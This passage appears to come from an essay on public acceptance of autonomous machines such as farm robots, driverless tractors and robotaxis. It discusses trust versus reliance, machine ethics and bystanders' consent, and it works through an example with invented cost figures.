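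Smaller machines would often be safer in a collision as well, but making a spraying robot smaller could make it more acceptable to the public without making its spray less dangerous. A small robot that releases the same chemical in the same wind could still expose a walker to it, and people may be less likely to complain because the robot looks harmless.

An adviser on livestock said that contact with animals matters greatly to consumers, who almost compare farm animals with their own pets. Another adviser thought that people in Japan like food from very clean surroundings and don't mind robots harvesting it, while some people in Europe want tomatoes grown in soil and picked by hand. These are impressions from people in the industry and don't measure public opinion.

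Pfeiffer, Gabriel and Gandorfer surveyed about 2,000 people in Germany for *Understanding the public attitudinal acceptance of digital farming technologies* (2021) and found that those who trusted farmers tended to view digital farming technology more favourably. For *Farmers' perspectives on field crop robots* (2021), Spykman and colleagues surveyed 174 farmers in Bavaria. Farmers with a lot of land leaned towards large autonomous tractors, and organic farmers towards small robots. The public may be most alarmed by the machines that suit the largest farms.

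Farmers seem willing to tolerate some mistakes. An arable farmer in the Dutch interviews said that people who weed by hand sometimes pull out an onion by accident, and that some crop damage from a robot would be acceptable too. This is reasonable for crop damage because the farmer who tolerates the mistake also bears the loss. The same reasoning would not apply if the robot injured a neighbour's dog.

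A developer of food-processing robots was less tolerant of machines that people have to adapt to. The developer described a robot with a flashing light that means, in effect, move aside or be crushed, and predicted that people would say it doesn't belong in their society.

### Would a moral machine earn trust?

Some machine ethicists think moral reasoning would make machines easier to accept. Vincent Wiegel writes that building artificial moral agents would increase people's confidence in autonomous systems that act for them. Susan and Michael Anderson suggest that machine ethics may be a more realistic response to public fears than stopping the machines' development. Their argument appeals to people who believe distrust is delaying a technology that would save lives.

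Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask whom or what the public would be trusting. To trust the algorithm, people need to know how it works and what alternatives the designers rejected. Trust in the designers requires a code of conduct, and trust in the development process requires independent standards and certificates. None of this requires the machine to reason about ethics. A certificate showing that a mower stopped for 99 of 100 dummy fawns would give a buyer more reason to trust it than a label describing it as moral.

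Some writers distinguish trust from reliance. When a friend lets you down you feel betrayed, but when a lift breaks down you are only disappointed, because you never thought it had intentions towards you. On this view, people can rely on a tractor but can't properly trust it. The distinction matters more for advertising than for engineering, because a company that encourages customers to trust a "caring" car may lead them to watch the road less carefully.

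Another of their objections is less convincing, because a machine can be unpredictable in some ways and dependable in others. They say machine ethicists can't consistently argue that machines need morality because they are unpredictable and also expect people to trust those machines. But people can trust AlphaGo to make a legal move without knowing which move it will make. A robotaxi's exact route around a parked van may be just as hard to predict, and passengers can still count on it to stop for a child.

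The experiments give the trust argument little support. People found an expressive computer that claimed to have emotions no more acceptable than an unemotional one, but a clear advantage in success rates persuaded most people who saw the comparison. This isn't a direct test, because having emotions is not the same as reasoning well about ethics. But it suggests that makers would gain more from publishing their results than from building moral reasoning into a car.

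### Whose acceptance should count?

Even if people came to accept moral machines, van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that people sometimes accept things that are not acceptable. Many people put up with tracking on their phones, for example, but that doesn't make it right. A sale is good evidence that a buyer wants the product, but it shows that the buyer agreed to a risk only if they understood it and could have refused.

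A robotaxi passenger can usually take a bus or an ordinary taxi instead, so paying for the ride is reasonable evidence that the passenger consents to their own risk. But the passenger can't consent on behalf of the cyclist next to the taxi. A seasonal worker who picks fruit beside a robot may lose the job by refusing, and a walker on a footpath may not know that the tractor in the field has no driver, so neither has meaningfully consented.

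Ryan and colleagues describe ethical co-design, in which engineers ask future users about their values so that a robot will behave in ways those users find acceptable. This should produce better tractors for farmers, but if the engineers consult only the tractor's users, they will leave out many of the people it could hit.

An example with invented numbers shows why the people at risk should have a say. A driverless tractor saves a farmer 10,000 euros a year but gives each of 100 regular walkers an extra one in a million chance of dying each year. If a life is worth 4 million euros, the risk to the walkers costs 400 euros a year. A warning sign and a slower speed near the path would remove the risk for 200 euros. A farmer who thought only about profit wouldn't spend the money, because the walkers would get all the benefit. If the walkers had a say, they would ask for both measures, and the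 farmer and walkers together would be better off.

Walkers with a veto could also demand a 5,000-euro fence to prevent the same 400 euros' worth of risk, or keep the tractor out altogether. This is a good reason to give them more say than buyers over the risk they face, but not a veto. A local council could, for instance, let walkers propose conditions and require the farmer to adopt them or explain publicly why they cost too much. Workers who object need protection from losing their jobs, which a union can provide more easily than an employer's questionnaire can.

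One objection is that nobody asked pedestrians before allowing human drivers on the road. That is true, although voters have had about a century to demand speed limits and crossings. The objection is strongest where machines reduce the danger to pedestrians, because pedestrians then have little to complain about. But if machines increase the danger to some group, such as cyclists, passengers' approval of the cars doesn't answer that group's complaint.

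Some bystanders might reject a machine that would make them safer. In Bigman and Gray's experiment, more than a quarter of people still chose the doctor over a computer with a 95% success rate. People's discomfort matters, but it is a weak reason to let more of their neighbours die. Before asking residents for their views, officials should at least show them the local injury rates for machines and human drivers side by side, because this kind of comparison changed most people's minds in the experiment.

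Majority opinion also needs limits when it concerns whom a machine should protect. If most residents of a town wanted cars to brake later for homeless people, the town would have no right to program cars that way, because homeless people have an equal claim to protection.

Animals can't accept or refuse these machines, so their interests affect survey results only if the people surveyed care about them. Visitors to the Moral Machine strongly preferred saving humans to saving pets, but they were choosing which would die. Their answers don't show that they would let a mower kill a fawn to save the farmer a few minutes.
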